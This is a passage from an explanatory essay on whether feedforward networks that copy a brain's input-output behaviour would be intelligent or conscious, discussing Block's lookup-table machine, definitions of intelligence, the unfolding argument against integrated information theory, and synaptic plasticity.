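Because networks of simple units are universal approximators, they can in principle approximate what a complex neuron does. The experiments support this by producing networks that imitate a detailed model of a neuron quite closely. Complex neurons therefore don't put a brain's input-output behaviour out of reach in principle, assuming that the models include everything that matters.

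Imitating a whole brain this way could still take an enormous amount of energy. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each needed the 8,000 parameters of the ELM neuron with branches, the whole brain would need about $7\times10^{14}$ parameters. Using every parameter once per millisecond would take about $7\times10^{17}$ multiplications per second. At a trillionth of a joule each, those would draw roughly 700,000 watts, while a brain runs on about 20. With the 10 million parameters of the convolutional network, the power would be over a thousand times higher. The power actually needed could be far lower than either estimate, because most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that are probably much easier to imitate, and intelligence may not require copying every spike.

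An artificial network that copied a brain's present behaviour would also have to learn as the brain does, and building one would require knowing how experience changes real synapses. Spieler and colleagues trained the ELM neuron by backpropagation through time, which works backwards through a record of the network's past states. They note that researchers don't consider this method biologically plausible, and warn against drawing conclusions from it about what a single biological neuron can learn.

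## Whether equal behaviour means equal intelligence

Suppose someone solved every practical problem and built a feedforward network that gave the same outputs as a person's brain for the same inputs. Under premise 4, such a network can copy intelligent behaviour, and premise 5 is the conclusion that loops and complex neurons don't matter for intelligence. That conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that anything that behaves as an intelligent person would is equally intelligent. Philosophers have disputed this assumption for decades, mostly without mentioning neural networks.

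### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that talks like a person but, in Block's view, has no intelligence at all. Block was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Because judges can be gullible, Block restated the idea without a judge, defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

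The machine works like this:

1. A large team lists every series of sentences that people could type in an hour. The list is finite, because people can type only so many letters in that time.
2. The team keeps only the series that read as conversations in which one side always replies sensibly. To decide what is sensible, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the judge's second remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

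The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. Block compares it to someone who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, as White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The moves are excellent, but they aren't evidence that the player is good at chess.

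One objection is that every machine would then owe its intelligence to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could give answers that nobody had programmed into it. The argument also applies beyond conversation, because eyes and ears can distinguish only a finite number of stimuli in a finite time. A robot with a big enough list could therefore act like a person in every situation for a fixed period.

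A three-layer network can implement such a list. Hornik and colleagues showed that $n$ hidden units are enough to produce any desired outputs for $n$ different inputs, so one hidden unit for each possible partial conversation would be enough. The network would always give the same reply to the same conversation, rather than choosing one at random. The universal approximation theorem therefore guarantees that some network can behave like a person for an hour, but if Block is right, that network might be no more intelligent than the list.

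Block's argument doesn't show that intelligence requires loops. Block imagines Martians who behave like us but process information very differently, and calls it chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument depends only on there being at least one unintelligent way to produce the right behaviour. Looking up stored replies may be one such way, but an unrolled recurrent network carries out the same calculations as the original, in the same order. Someone could therefore consistently accept that the unrolled network is intelligent while denying that a list of stored replies is.

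*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, the machine isn't an example of equal behaviour with unequal intelligence. Block had considered one difference in behaviour, the machine's inability to discuss events after the team made the list. But a person cut off from the news can't discuss recent events either, and is still intelligent.

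### The size of the list

Block starts from an estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and makes the admittedly arbitrary assumption that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives $(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}$ possible conversations. The observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

Block also describes a version that avoids a lot of repetition by storing one reply for each sequence of remarks the judge might have made so far. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, this version needs about $10^{750}$ replies. Even a five-minute test with four remarks from the judge would need about $10^{60}$ replies, more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

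Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is targeting a claim about what intelligence means. This is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies, but it is less effective against someone who thinks intelligence is partly the ability to manage without such a list. Block cites the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who thought an intelligent system must avoid an "exponential explosion" in the number of possibilities it searches. Scott Aaronson explored a similar reply in a 2011 essay on philosophy and computational complexity. On this view, a list that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation isn't intelligent, but a program with the same behaviour might be if its size grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the length.

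Size might matter because a program with a trillion stored numbers can't hold a separate reply for each of $10^{750}$ situations. It has to use rules that apply to enormous numbers of situations, much as the two-unit recurrent network computes whether a string has an odd number of 1s without storing an answer for every string.

Block makes three points against this reply:

- It concedes that intelligence depends on what happens inside a system, which is what Block set out to prove.
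- If "averting" the explosion means postponing it for long enough, a list shortened by clever tricks might still count as intelligent. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might not count, since brains may only postpone it too.
- A computer could imitate someone by calculating the motion of every particle in that person's body. Simulating twice as much time would take only about twice as many calculations, so nothing explodes, but Block still thinks the computer wouldn't be intelligent.

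The particle example is the least convincing of these. The simulation would reproduce everything that happens in the person's brain, so it is much closer to a person than the list is. Block admits that the verdict "takes some discussion".

For premise 5, the choice of feedforward network to replace the brain matters a great deal. By the formula of Jiao and colleagues, unrolling a recurrent network for ten times as many steps takes about a hundred times as many units. That growth is steep but polynomial, so a test that rejects systems for exponential growth rules out Block's list but not the unrolled network. The test may well rule out many three-layer replacements too, because they can need exponentially many units.

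### Intelligence as performance and as efficient learning

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates that environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program a weight of about one millionth, so simple environments count for much more.

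The reward depends only on what the agent does after each possible history, so two agents that give the same outputs for the same inputs get the same score, whatever their size and whether or not they contain loops. If intelligence means this score, the step to premise 5 is valid for any exact copy. However, the environments can run without limit, so a copy that works only for a fixed number of steps would fall behind after that, unless later rewards counted for very little.

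François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He objects to measuring performance alone because a designer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. If two systems begin with equal knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 10 rounds of practice and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by his definition. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this kind of learning.

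On this definition, networks with the same expressive power can differ greatly in intelligence. Delétang and colleagues' recurrent networks learned parity from short strings and then computed it for much longer ones, whereas an ordinary three-layer network would need training for every position.

If practice rounds count as inputs, Block's machine could store the replies that someone learning a game would give after every possible series of practice rounds. Its replies would then improve with practice exactly as a person's do. The machine can still score low under Chollet's definition, but only because the definition takes account of what is built into a system, which here includes every answer.

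An unrolled network is made of copies of the original recurrent network, all with the same weights, so it has no more built-in knowledge even though it has many more units. The two should therefore score about the same over the number of time steps for which the network was unrolled.

| View of intelligence | List of stored replies | Unrolled recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (Legg and Hutter) | As intelligent as the person, while the list lasts | As intelligent as the original, while its layers last |
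| Efficient learning (Chollet) | Very low | About the same as the original |
| Sensible replies without exponential growth | Not intelligent | Can be intelligent |
| Block | Not intelligent | Not settled by the argument |

None of these views makes a loop in itself necessary for intelligence. But on every view except the first, a feedforward network could match a person's outputs without being intelligent.

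### The unfolding argument

The best-known explicit use of the equivalence concerns consciousness, which is a separate question from intelligence. A system might solve problems well without experiencing anything, and an animal that can solve few problems might still feel pain.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, criticise what they call causal structure theories, which hold that a system is conscious if its parts affect one another in the right way. One such theory, recurrent processing theory, holds that the first forward sweep of visual signals is unconscious and that consciousness begins with feedback from higher brain areas. Another, integrated information theory (IIT), measures consciousness with a quantity called $\varphi$ (phi), which depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. A feedforward network always has a $\varphi$ of zero, so according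 to IIT it is never conscious.

The argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in consciousness research depend on people's reports of what they experience.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and the reverse is also true.
3. If two systems have the same input-output function, no experiment can distinguish them without measuring brain activity or other internal workings.
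4. Researchers can't assume at the outset that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because how the brain produces consciousness is what they want to find out.

The conclusion is that causal structure theories are either false or outside science. Their supporters must either accept that an unfolded network can be conscious, which means giving up the theory, or insist that it can't be, which no experiment can support.

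In one example, a surgeon replaces the parts of a brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that turns the same incoming pulses into the same outgoing ones. The rest of the brain receives exactly the signals it did before, so the patient still says that the rain sounds like music. According to a causal structure theory, the patient's experience of sound may have changed or disappeared, but they would never report it.

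Doerig and colleagues also make the reverse argument. They insert a highly integrated recurrent device into a feedforward network, followed by another feedforward network that exactly undoes the device's effect. The original network's behaviour stays the same, but $\varphi$ can be as high as they like.

They concede that feedforward versions often need many more neurons, and they think brains have loops because brain processing has to fit inside a skull. Their argument therefore doesn't suggest that an animal could do without loops in practice. They also expect $\varphi$ to rise and fall with consciousness in people, but only as a side effect of efficient processing. It might still be useful for detecting consciousness in patients.

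Supporters of IIT accept much of this. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) had already built a feedforward copy of a small recurrent system that matched its behaviour for at least four time steps, using chains of units to carry earlier states forward. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, add that such copies work only up to a maximum number of steps and generally need many more units. They conclude that such a copy would be unconscious even though it behaves identically. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, say the same of digital computers, which might one day do everything conscious people do while experiencing nothing like what we experience. Both sides can therefore agree that a feedforward system could behave as intelligently as a person, even though they disagree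 about whether it would feel anything.

### Timing and damage

Doerig and colleagues support their second premise by citing universal approximation theorems for three-layer and recurrent networks. *When philosophical nuance matters* calls this a fallacy, because the theorem for three-layer networks is about functions and the one for recurrent networks is about dynamical systems. A recurrent network's output depends on its own state as well as its input, so it can stay active without any input, as a brain does in dreams.

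This is a fair criticism, but as with premise 3, unrolling provides better support than the two theorems do. Given the starting state as an extra input, the unrolled network will reproduce the recurrent network's activity for any chosen number of steps, even with no other input.

Usher (2021) objects in *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness* that the equivalence may hold only for static functions from input to output, not for patterns over time or for how a network reacts when someone changes its structure.

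Timing is a serious problem for a three-layer network that has to receive the whole input before it can produce any output. An unrolled network can avoid this by taking one input and giving one output at each layer. If each layer takes as long as one step of the recurrent network, the outputs come at the same times. Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, object that unfolding still treats time as a series of separate moments, whereas experience may be continuous. If the steps are short enough, treating time this way should make very little difference to behaviour, at least over a limited time.

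Damage is harder to deal with. The two-unit recurrent network for parity and its unrolled copy give the same answers to the bits 1, 1, 0, 0. If we silence the second hidden unit of the recurrent network, it loses that unit at every step and simply counts the 1s. The unrolled copy has a separate second unit in each layer, so silencing only the one in the second layer has a different effect:

| Network | Answers at the four steps |
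|---|---|
| Either network, undamaged | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Recurrent, second unit silenced | 1, 2, 2, 2 |
| Unrolled, second unit of the second layer silenced | 1, 2, 0, 0 |

The unrolled network recovers after one wrong answer, while the recurrent one keeps giving the wrong answer. Usher is therefore right that equal behaviour before the damage doesn't guarantee equal behaviour afterwards.

Doerig and colleagues treat direct interventions, such as electrodes or magnetic stimulation of the brain, as additional inputs. In the parity example, we could give the unrolled network an extra input that silences the second unit in every layer, and the network would then also give 1, 2, 2, 2. This works for any intervention the designer has allowed for, but a copy designed only to match normal behaviour might react to an unexpected injury very differently from the original.

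*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* adds that unrolled networks can't repair themselves after someone changes them. That could matter for intelligence as well as consciousness, since people who lose an ability after a stroke can sometimes relearn it. The paper also suggests that unrolling a whole brain for even a few hundred milliseconds might take "supra-astronomical resources", which seems much too pessimistic. At one step per millisecond, unrolling 300 milliseconds would take about 300 copies of the brain's units. It wouldn't require a list of every possible input, which would be astronomically large.

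### Connections that change during use

The networks in the unfolding argument have fixed weights, while the strengths of a brain's connections change as it works, a property called plasticity. O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger argue in *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* (2025; published in a journal in June 2026) that rapid plasticity breaks the equivalence between a recurrent network and a static feedforward one. Schurger had also worked on the original argument.

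They reason that a plastic network doesn't compute one fixed function. Earlier inputs change its connections, so the same input can produce a different output later. In Closer to Truth's *O'Reilly-Shah's State Space Theory and Computational Dynamic Monism*, a summary that O'Reilly-Shah checked, the result is that no static feedforward network can match a plastic recurrent network over unlimited time.

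For a limited time, we can answer this by counting the changing weights as part of the network's state. Take a single connection whose strength $w$ starts at 1 and grows a little each time it carries a signal:

$$y[t]=w[t-1]\,x[t],\qquad w[t]=w[t-1]+0.1\,x[t]^2$$

If the input is 1 at every step, the first three outputs are 1, 1.1 and 1.2. The connection seems to compute a different function each time, but the third output is just

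$$y[3]=\big(1+0.1\,x[1]^2+0.1\,x[2]^2\big)\,x[3]$$

which is a fixed, continuous function of three inputs. A static feedforward network can approximate it as closely as desired for bounded inputs.

The same method works for a whole recurrent network. Suppose the loop weights $A$ change according to how active the units are together, with $\eta$ setting the speed of change:

$$h[t]=f\big(A[t-1]\,h[t-1]+B\,x[t]+c\big),\qquad A[t]=A[t-1]+\eta\,h[t]\,h[t]^{\top}$$

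If the state is the pair $(h,A)$, its update rule never changes, so we can unroll it for any number of steps. Clark and Abbott (2024) study a recurrent network this way in *Theory of Coupled Neuronal-Synaptic Dynamics*, treating the neurons' activity and connection strengths as variables that influence each other.

The unrolled network is larger and less exact than before. With 1,000 units, every layer has to carry forward 1,000 activities and a million loop weights. The rule also multiplies weights by activities, which ordinary units can only approximate, though as closely as necessary. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, so at one step per millisecond, carrying their strengths through an 80-year life would take at least $2.5\times10^{26}$ units. Plasticity makes the copy about a thousand times larger than one that carries only the activity of 86 billion neurons, but it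 doesn't make the copy impossible.

Unlimited time is a different matter, but plasticity isn't the deciding factor there. The parity network has fixed weights, and yet no single ordinary feedforward network can match it for strings of every length. On the other hand, some plastic networks do have a feedforward match that lasts forever. Suppose the connection above gradually returns to its original strength:

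$$w[t]=1+0.9\,(w[t-1]-1)+0.1\,x[t]^2$$

For inputs between −1 and 1, everything that happened more than 50 steps ago changes $w$ by at most about 0.005. A static feedforward network that always receives the latest 51 inputs can therefore match the output closely indefinitely. A memory that doesn't fade prevents a permanent match, whether the network being matched stores it in its activity or in its weights.

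Two other results show how interchangeable these kinds of storage can be. In *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations*, Aitken and Mihalas study a network with no recurrent connections that stores all the information it needs for a task in its changing synapses. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) proves that networks with fixed random weights can still approximate any continuous function if their biases change. A bias acts like a constant extra input, so a brain could change what it computes without changing any synapses.

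O'Reilly-Shah also argues that a brain constantly interacts with its surroundings, so nobody can specify its inputs in advance. But nobody has to specify them for an unrolled network, because it gives the right output for every possible series of inputs up to its maximum length, including series where later inputs depend on its earlier actions.

The more persuasive part of the reply is conditional. O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues say that their limits apply if consciousness arises from processes that extend over time and not from static input-output mappings. They don't claim to have shown that consciousness requires either recurrence or plasticity. Their result shows that a brain and a static network can't stay equivalent forever if the brain's changes last. But brains have finite lifespans, so for premise 5 the result makes a feedforward replacement harder to build without ruling one out.

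### Whether reports and behaviour are enough

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Several critics of the unfolding argument hold that consciousness research has to start from first-person experience, because we know directly that we are conscious. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer that science needs measurements, and that researchers can measure experience only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them.

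They also argue that IIT undermines itself. If two systems can behave identically while only one is conscious, consciousness makes no difference to what either does or says. In that case, people's reports of their experience can't be trusted, yet IIT starts from those reports.

*When philosophical nuance matters* replies that this standard of evidence would rule out too much. Many procedures can produce the same behaviour. For example, a computer can sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items or by splitting the list into smaller ones. If behaviour is the only primary evidence, theories that tie consciousness to a particular procedure are as untestable as theories that tie it to loops. Global workspace theory is one of the theories that tie it to a procedure. It holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its different parts. Block's machine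 could behave like a brain with a global workspace while only searching a list.

*When philosophical nuance matters* also quotes Herzog and colleagues' 2022 reply to a similar objection from Johannes Kleiner. They said that if we define the workspace by its function, the list has a workspace too. This is hard to accept if "function" means more than outward behaviour, because nothing in the list makes information available to different parts of a system.

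The critics would rather study people directly, for instance by briefly disrupting feedback in a volunteer's brain and asking whether the experience changes. Such experiments could show that human consciousness depends on feedback, but it would be hard to show that the loops themselves are responsible, because disrupting them also changes what the affected part of the brain computes. A feedforward implant that kept the computation the same would be a better test, but by Doerig and colleagues' argument, the patient's reports would also stay the same.

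*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) extends the argument to every kind of replacement, including lookup tables and the shortest program that gives the same outputs. This creates a dilemma for any theory of consciousness. If the theory implies a different conclusion about the replacement, it conflicts with the behavioural evidence, which hasn't changed, but if its conclusion is always the same, it only restates that evidence. Hoel concludes that current language models can't be conscious, because they don't keep learning while in use, and that theories based on continual learning escape the dilemma. Hoel points out that the proofs about plastic recurrent networks don't separate the effect of plasticity from that of recurrence. However, for an experiment of limited length, a large enough lookup table could also contain the replies that a learning person would give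 after every possible history. Theories based on continual learning therefore need a reason other than behaviour to exclude such tables.

The computer scientist J. Mark Bishop argues more broadly, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (2021), that no computation understands anything. If he is right, a recurrent network and its feedforward copy both lack understanding.
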